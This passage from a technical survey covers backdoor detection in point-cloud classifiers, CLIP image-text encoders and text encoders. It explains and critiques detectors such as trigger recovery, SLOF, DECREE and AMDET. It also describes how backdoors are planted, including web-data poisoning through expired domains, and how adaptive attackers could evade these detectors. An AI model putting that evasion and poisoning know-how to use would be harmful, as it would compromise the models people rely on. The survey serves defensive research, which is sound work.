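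The detector then calculates three quantities for each source class. The average distance from the common location to the source objects is $r_s$, and the average distance to objects of the estimated target class is $r_t$. The third, $w$, measures how well the individual locations agree with the common one. It starts as the average cosine similarity between their directions from the origin, where the clouds are usually centred. The detector then rescales these averages so that the lowest of the 40 classes gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The final statistic is

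$$r = w\,\frac{r_t}{r_s}.$$

The table shows how this works with invented numbers.

| Situation (illustrative) | $r_s$ | $r_t$ | $w$ | $1/r_s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair of classes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic backdoor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Planted backdoor | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 10 | 3.8 |

Distance to the source objects alone can't separate the last two rows. The full statistic gives the intrinsic backdoor a low value because its location is close to the target objects and the individual searches give inconsistent results.

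The correction depends on where the attacker puts the cluster. An attacker who knows the statistic could put it where objects of the target class have points, which would reduce $r_t$ and make the backdoor look intrinsic. Xiang and colleagues did not test this. Rescaling also makes $w$ purely relative, so some class gets a value of 1 even in a clean classifier, and a planted backdoor would get $r = 0$ if its source class had the lowest agreement of the 40 classes.

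### Deciding whether the largest value is abnormal

The defender now has 40 values of $r$ but no clean classifier to compare them with, so the baseline for a suspect class has to come from the other classes. The detector sets aside the largest value and fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the rest.

If a cluster of points that the attacker trained on chairs also turns stools into tables, both classes will have abnormally large values of $r$. Leaving the second value in the fit would make large values seem normal, so the detector excludes from the fit every class with the same estimated target as the class with the largest $r$. In one attacked PointNet, two source classes whose estimated target was the attacker's had values of $r$ that stood out from all the others.

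If there are $K$ classes and the detector sets aside $J$ of them, the p-value is

$$\mathrm{pv} = 1-G(r_{\max})^{K-J},$$

where $G(r_{\max})$ is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below the largest value. The p-value is the probability that the largest of $K-J$ independent ordinary values would exceed $r_{\max}$. The detector reports a backdoor if it is below 0.05.

With 40 classes and two set aside, the exponent is 38. If $G = 0.999$, the p-value is $1-0.999^{38}\approx 0.037$, so the detector reports a backdoor. If $G = 0.998$, the p-value is about 0.073 and it does not. A single ordinary value would exceed $G = 0.998$ only 0.2% of the time, but at least one of 38 would do so about 7% of the time. Detection requires $G$ above about 0.9987, so the result depends heavily on the extreme tail of a curve that the defender has fitted to 38 numbers.

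### Results on ModelNet40

Xiang and colleagues tested nine backdoored classifiers and trained a clean counterpart for each. Seven were PointNet models, each backdoored by a PCBA attack with 15 poisoned clouds and a different pair of classes. The other two were a PointNet++ model and a DGCNN model, both attacked using one of the same pairs. The defender had ten clean clouds per class, all correctly classified and none from the training data.

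The detector found eight of the nine backdoors and named the correct target class each time. It missed an attack on PointNet with a p-value of 0.054, just above the threshold. It raised no false alarms on the nine clean classifiers. The researchers also tried simpler versions of the statistic on the same 18 models, with these results at the 0.05 threshold:

| Statistic | Backdoors missed (of 9) | Clean models flagged (of 9) |
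|---|---|---|
| $1/r_s$ | 2 | 4 |
| $r_t/r_s$ | 3 | 2 |
| $w/r_s$ | 1 | 4 |
| $w\,r_t/r_s$ (full) | 1 | 0 |

Intrinsic backdoors are therefore common enough to make the plain version of the assumption unreliable. With distance alone, the clean PointNet++ had a p-value of 0.000008, which would look like strong evidence of an attack. The full statistic raised it to 0.99. However, the extra terms don't always help. The version without $r_t$ detected the attack that the full statistic missed (p = 0.014), but it missed the attack on DGCNN.

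The full statistic ranked all nine backdoored models as more suspicious than every clean one. Any p-value threshold between 0.054 and 0.093 (the lowest value among the clean models) would have separated the two groups perfectly, but a defender couldn't have known this range in advance.

Nine clean models are too few to estimate the false positive rate well. A detector that flagged 28% of clean classifiers would still flag none of nine about one time in 20. The detector may also raise more false alarms than its threshold implies. Well-calibrated p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 for clean models, so three or four of the nine would be below 0.4, but eight were. A likely cause is that the detector leaves the largest value out of the fit even when the model is clean, which makes that value look more extreme than it is.

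The test on other architectures was even smaller, covering one backdoored PointNet++ and one DGCNN. Xiang and colleagues didn't report how close the recovered points were to the attacker's clusters, so it is unclear whether a defender could use the recovered points for the kind of repair that worked on images.

### Triggers that one point cannot imitate

The researchers tested the detector against only one attack, PCBA, so its likely performance on other triggers has to be inferred from how it works.

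| Attack | Change to the cloud | Expected result of the search | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA | Cluster near objects of one class | Finds the location | Measured, 8 of 9 detected |
| PointBA-I | Same ball on objects of any class | May find the location, but the p-value test breaks down | Inferred |
| PointBA-O | Rotation of the whole object | Finds no trigger | Inferred |
| IRBA | Smooth bending | Finds no trigger | Inferred |
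| SRBA | Shift in surface normals or laser intensity | Finds no trigger | Inferred |
| iBA | Different small changes to each object | Finds no trigger | Inferred |
| STONE | Ball whose position selects the target | May find locations, but they can hide one another | Inferred |

A rotation adds no points, so a search over locations for an inserted point cannot recover it. The search would still return 40 locations, and the classifier would probably pass as clean. The underlying assumption may still hold, because a turn of about 10° sends most objects to the target class in a model with PointBA-O's backdoor. A defender who suspected a rotation could search for the smallest angle that sends most objects to each class, then compare the angles. The assumption also fits SRBA, for which a defender could search for the smallest effective shift in the extra channels. Ning and colleagues do not include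 trigger recovery among the point-cloud defences they review.

Both searches require the defender to guess the type of trigger. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), which comes partly from the same research group, makes this criticism of reverse engineering in general. The problem is worse for IRBA because its bending depends on many settings. Gao and colleagues used 16 anchor points, a rotation of 5° and a scaling setting of 5, but their attack still succeeded about 90% of the time with much weaker bending, when the rotation and scaling settings were both 2. A search for the smallest effective deformation might therefore find one, but would have to explore far more possibilities than a search over three coordinates.

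Sample-specific triggers challenge the assumption that one trigger works across objects. iBA, for example, changes each object differently, so there may be no single change to the coordinates that works on most chairs. Finding a separate change for each cloud wouldn't show that the classifier is backdoored, because a small change designed for one object can also fool a clean classifier.

The changes may still have a common effect inside the network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes FeatureRE, an image method that searches for this effect in feature space. It relies on the observation that the features of triggered images lie on a common hyperplane, even when the trigger changes different pixels in each image. FeatureRE detected backdoors with 93% accuracy in image tests that included the warping attack WaNet.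 A version for PointNet could look for a common change in the pooled feature vector instead of a common location.

### Triggers that work on every class

The detector could fail on PointBA-I, even though the attack seems an easy case because its trigger is an added ball. The trigger works on objects of any class, so if the search succeeds, all 39 other classes of ModelNet40 should point to the attacker's target. The detector would then set aside all 39 because they share an estimated target, leaving one value, which is too few to fit a distribution. A defender who saw all 39 classes agree would be highly suspicious, but the published procedure has no rule for this case.

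The ball's position can also make $w$ unreliable. Gao and colleagues scaled objects to fit in a sphere of radius 1 and placed the ball at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), less than 0.09 from the centre. Since $w$ compares the directions of recovered locations from the centre, an error of 0.1 in a location could reverse its direction. The searches would then appear to disagree even if they all ended close to the real trigger.

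Shan, Lian and Wang (2025), in *STONE*, extended PointBA-I to several target classes. The attacker always uses the same small sphere and chooses the target class by changing its position. For example, placing the sphere near one corner of the box surrounding the point cloud might select "table", and placing it near the opposite corner might select "girl". Their main tests used four positions, as far apart as possible. A second version of the attack marked each target with a pair of spheres.

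The sphere's position separates the targets well. When Shan and colleagues moved a sphere away from its training position, its success rate tended to fall with distance, from nearly 100% to about 5% at 0.26. With four targets and 1% of ModelNet40's training set poisoned, or about 25 clouds per target, single spheres succeeded 94.4% of the time on PointNet and pairs 99.4%. Clean accuracy was 86.5% with single spheres and 87.9% with pairs, compared with 87.9% for an unpoisoned PointNet.

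Shan and colleagues tested STONE against statistical outlier removal but not against trigger recovery. Judging from the formulas, an attack with several target classes could defeat the detector. If the search finds a planted backdoor for all 40 classes, with ten classes pointing to each of the four targets, the detector would set aside only the ten values that share a target with the largest. The other 30 values would also come from planted backdoors, so the largest might not stand out.

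A search by target class might work better. The four targets would be 10% of the labels, and Neural Cleanse still worked on a traffic-sign model when eight of its 43 labels (19%) were backdoored. With more than eight, the outlier test became unreliable, although the search still recovered the correct triggers. On point clouds, many target classes may have no nearby location that works, but the defender could record a very large distance for each failed search.

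STONE's corner positions could also make the trigger harder to detect, because the detector relies on the trigger being close to the source objects. A corner of the box may be far from them, which would increase $r_s$ and make $r$ less unusual. However, isolated points are easier to filter. In tests on ShapeNetPart, deleting the ten most isolated points of each cloud reduced the success rate of single spheres from nearly 100% to between 15% and 24%. Deleting eight had almost no effect. Each sphere contains 1% of a cloud's points, or about ten in a cloud of 1,024, so deleting only eight leaves part of the trigger in place. Pairs of spheres contain twice as many points and remained effective at both settings.

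### Later work on trained models

Trigger recovery is much more developed outside 3D classification. Reese and colleagues report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran competitions in detecting backdoored models, and call trigger inversion arguably its most successful approach. They list AUROC values from 0.61 to 1.00 across 17 rounds, which covered images, text, object detection, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, but not point clouds. They warn that trigger inversion methods assume a consistent trigger that is small in feature space, and that adapting a detector to a new kind of data took significant work.

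K-Arm, one of the programme's methods, could make searches over pairs of classes more practical. It repeatedly chooses which label to work on, favouring those whose triggers are small or shrinking quickly, so it doesn't have to run every search to the end. This reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. On ModelNet40, a similar rule could concentrate the search on the few of the 1,560 pairs that show early progress.

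Attackers can also make the search harder. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack that changes how quickly a model's output varies around triggered inputs. It bypassed gradient-based recovery while the backdoor remained effective. An attacker might similarly train a point-cloud classifier to respond only to a cluster in a very precise position, so that the gradient gives little guidance on where to move an inserted point until it is almost in that position. The attacker would then have to place the trigger just as precisely, which would be difficult with a physical object and a laser scanner.

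MM-BD avoids guessing the trigger type by not recovering a trigger at all. For each class $k$, it starts from random inputs and searches for the one that gives the class the largest lead over its closest rival:

$$\max_x\Big[h_k(x)-\max_{j\ne k}h_j(x)\Big].$$

A successful backdoor tends to make this lead abnormally large for the target class, whatever the trigger looks like. The method needs no clean samples, but it was designed for image classifiers. With point clouds, the defender would have to limit the coordinates, because the lead might otherwise keep growing as points moved outwards.

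An owner can also try to repair a classifier without finding the trigger. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) retrains point-cloud models with PointBA and PCBA backdoors for 20 epochs on 400 clean clouds, the same number that Xiang and colleagues' defender had for ModelNet40. But the owner can't learn from repair alone whether the classifier had a backdoor or which class the attacker was targeting.

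## Detecting poison in paired image and text data and in the encoders trained on it

Detectors for classifiers usually rely on a list of classes. Spectral signatures score samples one label at a time, and Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label. An image-text encoder such as CLIP learns from pictures with free-form captions, so its trainer has no labels to group the pictures by. Someone who downloads the encoder has no fixed set of classes to search for triggers.

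*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker can reach an almost perfect success rate against contrastive training on web data by altering 0.01% of the image-text pairs, while attacks on supervised classifiers generally need to alter 1% to 10% of the data. The basic attack adds a small patch to pictures as the trigger and pairs them with captions such as "a photo of a banana", so the trained encoder places any picture with the patch close to such captions. The clean-label version adds the patch only to pictures whose captions already mention bananas.

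An attacker can get such pairs into a web dataset fairly easily. Curators often publish only a list of links, so the attacker can buy expired domains still on the list and put different images there. Huang and colleagues cite a cost of about $10 to poison 0.01% of a dataset and $10,000 to poison 0.1%.

### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP features

Huang and colleagues train a CLIP model on the suspect data. They then draw random batches of 2,048 pairs and measure how isolated each image's feature vector is among the image and caption vectors in its batch. The simplest measure is $d_k(q)$, the distance from a vector $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 16$ by default.

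Some regions of feature space are naturally sparse, so a long distance may mean only that the picture shows something unusual. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by comparing $q$ with its own neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)} .$$

A score near 1 means that $q$ is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a higher score means that it is more isolated.

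Suppose five clean samples lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, a poisoned sample lies at 10, and $k = 2$. The poisoned sample's two nearest neighbours are at 4 and 3, so the distance to its second-nearest neighbour is 7. The same distance is 2 for the sample at 4 and 1 for the sample at 3, which gives the poisoned sample a score of $(7/2 + 7/1)/2 = 5.25$. The clean sample at 4, on the edge of its group, scores 2. The table adds two more poisoned samples close to the first.

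| Poisoned samples at | $k$ | $d_k$, poisoned (at 10) | $d_k$, clean (at 4) | SLOF, poisoned | SLOF, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 5.25 | 2 |
| 10, 10.5, 11 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10, 10.5, 11 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.26 | 1.5 |

In the second row, each poisoned sample's two nearest neighbours are also poisoned, so its distance to them is small. Raising $k$ to 3 makes the distance large again, because the third neighbour has to be a clean sample. SLOF still ranks the clean sample as more suspicious than the poisoned one, because two of the poisoned sample's three neighbours are just as isolated as it is.

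Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) refines SLOF by raising each ratio to the power of the local intrinsic dimensionality around the neighbour, which measures how fast the number of samples grows with distance. In a two-dimensional region, doubling the distance cuts the density to a quarter, so the power is 2. With that power, the score of 5.25 in the first row would become $(3.5^2 + 7^2)/2 \approx 30.6$.

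Poisoned samples share a trigger, so in the full dataset they form a tight group away from the clean samples. Random batches break up this group. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisoned samples on average, so a poisoned sample is usually the only one in its batch. Its neighbours are then all clean and far away, as in the first row.

### Detection scores on CC3M

Most of the tests used CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. Many links had expired, so Huang and colleagues could obtain only 2.3 million image-caption pairs. At a poison rate of 0.01%, about 230 of these pairs were poisoned. The table gives the AUROC for models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, a standard convolutional network.

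| Attack | Poison rate | Attack success | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Cognitive Distillation | SafeCLIP | $d_k$ | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 100% | 0.279 | 0.972 | 0.834 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 95.0% | 0.635 | 0.487 | 0.469 | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 0.617 | 0.983 | 0.464 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.1% | 83.8% | 0.561 | 0.992 | 0.858 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
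| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 74.7% | 0.532 | 0.953 | 0.781 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| One chosen image, no trigger | 0.01% | 100% | 0.554 | 1.000 | 0.817 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

DAO's scores were almost identical to SLOF's. The three other methods in the table are dedicated backdoor defences. Anti-Backdoor Learning treats the samples with the lowest training loss as suspicious. Its AUROC was 0.279, which means that poisoned pairs tended to have higher losses than clean ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this failure to noise, because the contrastive loss for a pair depends on which other pairs are in the batch, but noise alone would push the AUROC towards 0.5. The method averaged the loss over the first ten of 30 training epochs, and the model may need longer than that to learn a trigger from so few examples.

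Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of an image that produces the same output as the whole. It did well on most triggers but no better than chance on the clean-label attack, possibly because the model learns from more varied captions in that attack. SafeCLIP, which sorts pairs into safe and risky during training, gave inconsistent results.

Scoring the whole dataset took about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation. These times exclude training the CLIP model that supplies the features, which takes about 100 processor-hours.

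The results varied more when the image encoder was a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The AUROC of $d_k$ fell to 0.692 for the clean-label attack and 0.783 for the attack with several targets. These attacks succeeded only 19% and 36% of the time on this encoder, so the model may not have learned the triggers well enough to separate the poisoned samples. WaNet doesn't fit this explanation, because it succeeded only 12% of the time and $d_k$ still reached 0.985. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 model and then training any other encoder on what is left.

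Most alarms are still false because poison is so rare. For the patch attack, SLOF flagged 0.25% of clean pairs at the threshold that caught 95% of the poison. That amounts to about 5,700 clean pairs alongside 218 poisoned ones, so fewer than 4% of the alarms are correct. For the clean-label attack, it would flag around 258,000 clean pairs.

Even so, discarding suspicious pairs worked well. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained new models on the rest. The success rate of the patch attack fell from 100% to zero, and that of the clean-label attack from 95% to zero. The photo-filter attack still succeeded 9.6% of the time, and the attack with several targets 15%. For the patch attack, accuracy on ImageNet without further training fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Training with SafeCLIP on the poisoned data stopped the patch attack but left the photo-filter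 attack with a success rate of 54.5%.

The 17% accuracy is very low because the models learned from so few pairs. On two larger datasets, CC12M and RedCaps, SLOF's AUROC was 0.995 and 0.937 respectively for the patch attack, and 0.897 and 0.893 for the clean-label attack. Both datasets are still far smaller than the one used to train the original CLIP.

### Where sparsity stops holding

If isolation depends on poisoned samples being rare within a batch, detection should fail once a batch contains more than 16 of them. Huang and colleagues tested higher poison rates with the patch trigger. The second column of the table gives the average number of poisoned samples in a batch of 2,048.

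| Poison rate | Poisoned samples per batch | $k$ | AUROC of $d_k$ | AUROC of SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 16 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 102 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 205 | 16 | 0.954 | 0.630 |
| 10% | 205 | 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last two rows fit the explanation well. With 205 poisoned samples in a batch, the 16 nearest neighbours of each can all be poisoned, while the 256th has to be clean. SLOF degrades more than $d_k$ because it compares poisoned samples with one another, as in the small example. But the explanation doesn't account for the near-perfect scores at 5%, where each poisoned sample also shares the batch with far more than 16 others. Poisoned samples may also lie farther from one another than clean samples do.

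Poisoning 5% or 10% of a web dataset would be extremely expensive, so the failure at 10% matters little for CLIP. It could matter more for a small curated dataset.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and controls training. This attacker adds the poisoned samples' SLOF scores to the training loss so the model learns to make those samples look less isolated. SLOF's AUROC rose from 0.999 to 1.000, and clean accuracy fell from 17.0% to 15.9%. The researchers explain that the attacker can adjust a sample's density only relative to the samples in a training batch, while the detector draws different samples.

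This is a strange test for a method that protects trainers, since a trainer who runs the detector also controls the loss. A more realistic attacker would change the data, for example by giving some triggered images correct captions. Qi, Xie and colleagues did this with labels to weaken latent separability in classifiers, but Huang and colleagues did not try it with captions.

The sparsity also seems to depend on how the encoder learns. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) state in *DEFUSE* that the density property doesn't hold for backdoors in contrastive encoders trained on images alone.

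### The birthday cakes in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on CC3M without adding any poison and checked the highest-scoring images by hand. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions. This helps explain why removing 10% of the data did so little harm.

Others looked alike and had the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These images appear 798 times and make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the rate that is enough for a deliberate patch attack. The researchers suspected that models trained on the data had learned the cake as a trigger, although nobody had intended it.

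To check, they adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a mask and pattern that move any picture's feature vector towards the vector of the cake caption. They ran the search on their own CC3M model and on a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. When they added the recovered patterns to ImageNet pictures, the models matched them to the cake caption 92.4% and 98.9% of the time. As a control, they searched twice for a pattern that would make pictures match "a photo of great white shark". These patterns worked only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time.

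The control is not a fair comparison, because the cake search started from a cake image with a mask that covered the whole picture, while the shark searches started from random patterns. A picture mostly covered by a birthday cake should match a caption about a birthday cake, even in a model with no backdoor. The result is convincing only if the final mask was small, but Huang and colleagues do not report its size. Starting the control from a photograph of a shark would have been a better test.

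The OpenCLIP model also learned from CC12M, not CC3M, and the researchers don't report how often the cake images appear there. The case is good evidence that density scores can find repeated, suspicious material in real data, but weaker evidence that a released model contains an accidental backdoor.

### Scanning an encoder without classes

Scanning a classifier trained on a downloaded encoder may miss a backdoor in the encoder if the classifier's task doesn't include the attacker's target. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) built an encoder that encoded images containing a trigger much like a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse gave a digit classifier built on this encoder an anomaly index of 2.18, just above its detection threshold of 2. Classifiers for traffic signs and everyday objects built on the same encoder scored 1.49 and 1.23,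 so they passed as clean.

Their own method, DECREE, looks for the effect that a trigger has on any task. In one backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity between the features of 1,024 different images was 0.244 without the trigger and 0.990 with it. In a clean encoder, the same pattern raised the similarity only from 0.219 to 0.292. DECREE therefore searches for the smallest pattern that makes the features of different images collapse together. With a mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ that turn each image $x_p$ into $x'_p$, as in Neural Cleanse, it solves

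$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(E(x'_p),E(x'_q)\big) > 0.99,$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $N$ the number of images in a batch. A clean encoder should need a large pattern to meet this condition. The score is the size of the mask as a share of the largest possible input. For example, a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a mask with a total of 172 scores 0.056. DECREE flags encoders that score below 0.1.

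Feng, Tao and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It found 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean ones. The three it missed were all CLIP encoders whose backdoor target was a set of captions. The researchers suggest that with several captions, the features of triggered images can cluster around several points instead of one, which makes them less alike. A scan took only 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders, because DECREE runs one search instead of one per class. It also worked with clean images from a different dataset, so the user doesn't need the original training data.

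There is less evidence for CLIP itself than the total suggests. Each of the two CLIP attacks had 12 clean encoders for comparison, all with the same architecture. Most of the other encoders were trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

DECREE also relies on the trigger being compact. It missed CTRL, which spreads its trigger over the whole image, scoring it at about 0.23. Feng, Tao and colleagues treat such triggers as outside their scope and found that WaNet's warping hardly worked on an image-only encoder, with a success rate of 10%. On CLIP, however, Huang and colleagues reached an 84% success rate with WaNet by poisoning 0.1% of the pairs.

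### Keeping the embeddings spread out

An attacker who knows about DECREE can try to stop the features from collapsing. Feng, Tao and colleagues added a penalty for similarity between triggered images to the attacker's training objective. They trained ten encoders for each weight of the penalty, with these average results:

| Weight of the penalty | Attack success | DECREE score | Below the 0.1 threshold |
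|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0.056 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 0.084 | Yes |
| 1 | 69.9% | 0.140 | No |
| 2 | 31.0% | 0.276 | No |

The two goals conflict because the backdoor moves every triggered image close to one target, which also brings the images close to one another. The researchers conclude that evading DECREE while keeping a high success rate is difficult. But a trigger that works 70% of the time could be enough for an attacker who can try more than once, and weights between 0.5 and 1 might give a better compromise.

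Other attacks shape the whole distribution of triggered features. One narrows the gap between triggered and clean samples and spreads the triggered ones out within the target class. This attack should be harder for DECREE to detect because the triggered features vary like those of real images in the target class (trucks, for example) instead of clustering at a single point.

### Triggers in the text

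DECREE scans only image encoders, but text encoders can also have backdoors. A trigger word or phrase in the prompt makes a backdoored text encoder return the features of an unrelated target. An image generator that uses the encoder might then draw a cat regardless of what else the prompt describes.

Searching for such a trigger is difficult because text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), which a gradient can't change gradually. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a trigger of length $k$ give $V^k$ candidates. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid this difficulty by looking for a side effect of the trigger, which they call feature assimilation. When a prompt contains a trigger, the encoder gives all its tokens similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8, clearly higher than in prompts without a trigger.

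They trace this to attention, the mechanism by which each token takes in information from others. In a clean encoder, most of the attention goes to the marker at the start of the prompt, but in a backdoored encoder it shifts to the trigger, so every token takes in the trigger's content.

A clean encoder also concentrates its attention on one token, the start marker, but that token contributes little content. Suppose each token's output is 90% of the favoured token's vector and 10% of its own, and all these vectors are at right angles to each other. If they all have length 1, two outputs have a cosine similarity of $0.81/(0.81+0.01) = 0.99$. If the favoured token's vector has length 0.1 instead, the similarity is $0.0081/(0.0081+0.01) = 0.45$, and the other words keep more of their own meaning.

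The detector AMDET inserts an artificial vector $v$ after the start marker of 4,000 ordinary prompts. It can adjust $v$ gradually because $v$ doesn't have to correspond to a real word. AMDET searches for a vector that makes the tokens within each prompt similar, moves the output away from the prompt's original meaning, and makes the output differ from an anchor model's. The anchor is an earlier version of the encoder, such as OpenAI's official CLIP, that the defender assumes is clean.

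Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that this search also succeeds on clean encoders. In the official CLIP text encoder, it recovered a vector that made an image generator produce nearly the same picture for every prompt. They call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to the universal patterns that fool ordinary image classifiers.

To separate natural features from planted ones, AMDET examines how the search loss changes around the recovered vector. Training on a backdoor tends to leave a smooth bowl in the loss surface, while the surface around a natural feature is irregular. AMDET computes the loss on a two-dimensional grid and measures the curvature at each point in two perpendicular directions. Both are positive in a bowl, but one is negative at a saddle. AMDET reports a backdoor only if at least 80% of the curvatures are positive and nearly all test prompts show the other two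 effects (similar tokens and a changed meaning).

The test of AMDET covered 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean text encoders, based on CLIP, LongCLIP (a version for longer prompts) and SigLIP (a similar model with a different training loss). On average, 92% of AMDET's alarms were correct and it detected 89% of the backdoors, taking about five and a half minutes per model. On SigLIP encoders, it raised no false alarms but missed a fifth of the backdoors.

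On CLIP, it caught 92% of the backdoors with text targets, and 87% of its alarms were correct. Half the models were clean, so it flagged about 13% of the clean ones. The curvature test therefore still leaves many natural features that look planted. In a separate test, raising its threshold from 80% to 90% increased the share of correct alarms only from 76% to 78%, while the share of backdoors caught fell from 97% to 90%. The clean models were all fine-tuned from the same three encoders, so they probably share many natural features, and an encoder from another family could behave differently.

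AMDET needs no knowledge of the trigger or the training data, but it detected no backdoors when the researchers left out the comparison with the anchor model. A user who downloads an encoder trained from scratch may have no clean predecessor to use as the anchor.

An attacker can try to prevent assimilation, much as in the test of DECREE. Wang, Zhang and colleagues penalised similarity between tokens while training the backdoor, but AMDET still caught 97.1% of the models, compared with 97.5% without the penalty. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 97.5%. The researchers don't report how much the penalty reduced the similarity, so it may have been too weak to hide the backdoor.

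### Backdoors outside the encoders

A scan of both encoders can still miss a backdoor in a component added to them. Companies often adapt CLIP through prompt tuning, which leaves the encoders unchanged and adds a small network that generates part of the text prompt for each image. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers a contractor who plants a backdoor in this network. The trigger barely changes the image's features, but it makes the network generate a prompt that favours the target class. A method such as DECREE would find no backdoor in the encoder.

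This setting again has a list of classes, so a detector can search each one. For each candidate class, CLIP-Inspector looks for a faint change, at most 4/255 per pixel, that makes 1,000 unrelated images match that class. It treats a class as suspicious if the search succeeds unusually often and easily compared with the other classes. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly and had an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse looks for small patches, so it can't reproduce a faint trigger that covers the whole image.

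### Screening pictures in use

A service that only receives pictures can check each one for a trigger by comparing it with different descriptions. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write two kinds of text for every class. One describes the class in detail, such as the shape and colour of a goldfish, and the other adds an unrelated sentence to the class name. A clean picture's similarity to the text changes a good deal between the two kinds. A triggered picture's similarity changes less, because the trigger has no meaning that the detailed descriptions could match. The method adds up the differences over all classes and treats a low total as suspicious.

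On ImageNet, BDetCLIP's average AUROC was between 0.946 and 0.975, depending on the target class. TeCo, which compares kinds of image corruption, scored between 0.881 and 0.945, and STRIP did worse than chance. BDetCLIP doesn't need altered copies of each image, so it screened 50,000 images in about three minutes, while TeCo took more than ten hours. On BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, BDetCLIP's AUROC fell to 0.694, below STRIP's 0.794. Niu and colleagues left testing against attackers who know about the method to future work.

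DEFUSE instead checks whether an image's features still describe the image. Chen and colleagues train an image generator to rebuild pictures from the encoder's features, then compare each rebuilt picture's subject with the original's. If a photograph of a ship is rebuilt as a truck, the input probably contains a trigger. They report better detection than earlier methods, including on attacks that align triggered features with clean ones. *DeDe* (2024) describes a related approach using a decoder.

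### Encoders that join point clouds and language

Several newer models connect 3D shapes with text. ULIP and OpenShape train a point-cloud encoder to match CLIP's features for pictures and descriptions of the same object. PointLLM passes point-cloud features to a language model that can answer questions about the shape. There seems to be no published method for detecting backdoors in such models.

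Even the attacks have received little attention. Yang and colleagues note that research on point-cloud backdoors has mainly dealt with classifiers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of robustness in point-based 3D vision-language models, but it covers adversarial inputs, not backdoors. We can therefore only infer how well the image-text methods would work on these models.

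The sparse-neighbourhood test needs only feature vectors, so a trainer could run it unchanged on point clouds. Low poison rates would not be a problem, because at PCBA's rate of 0.17% a batch of 2,048 would contain only three or four poisoned clouds, well below $k = 16$. But ULIP and OpenShape keep CLIP's features fixed and move only those of the point clouds. Training would pull a poisoned chair with a caption about a table towards a region where real tables already lie, and the chair might have many close neighbours there. The density property fails in image-only encoders, which is another reason not to assume that it holds for point clouds.

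DECREE's central idea should carry over better, because a trigger that sends every shape to one target has to make different shapes' features alike. The search would need a new description of the trigger. For an added cluster, a defender could insert a single point $c$, as in Xiang and colleagues' detector for PCBA, and solve

$$\min_c\sum_X d(c,X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(E(X_p\cup\{c\}),E(X_q\cup\{c\})\big) > 0.99,$$

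where $d(c,X)$ is the distance from the point to the cloud $X$. The distance matters because of max pooling. A point far from every object might supply most of the maxima in a clean encoder too, and so make all shapes look alike. A single point may also be too weak to cause a complete collapse, in which case the defender would have to insert several or accept a lower similarity. Rotations and smooth bending would need searches of their own, as they do for classifiers.

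A defender could run AMDET unchanged on the text encoder that ULIP or OpenShape takes from CLIP. They could also run BDetCLIP, since these models compare shapes with sentences. However, a point cloud without colour can match only the parts of a description that concern shape, so the similarity scores of clean clouds may change less when the text changes, which would make clean clouds harder to tell from triggered ones.

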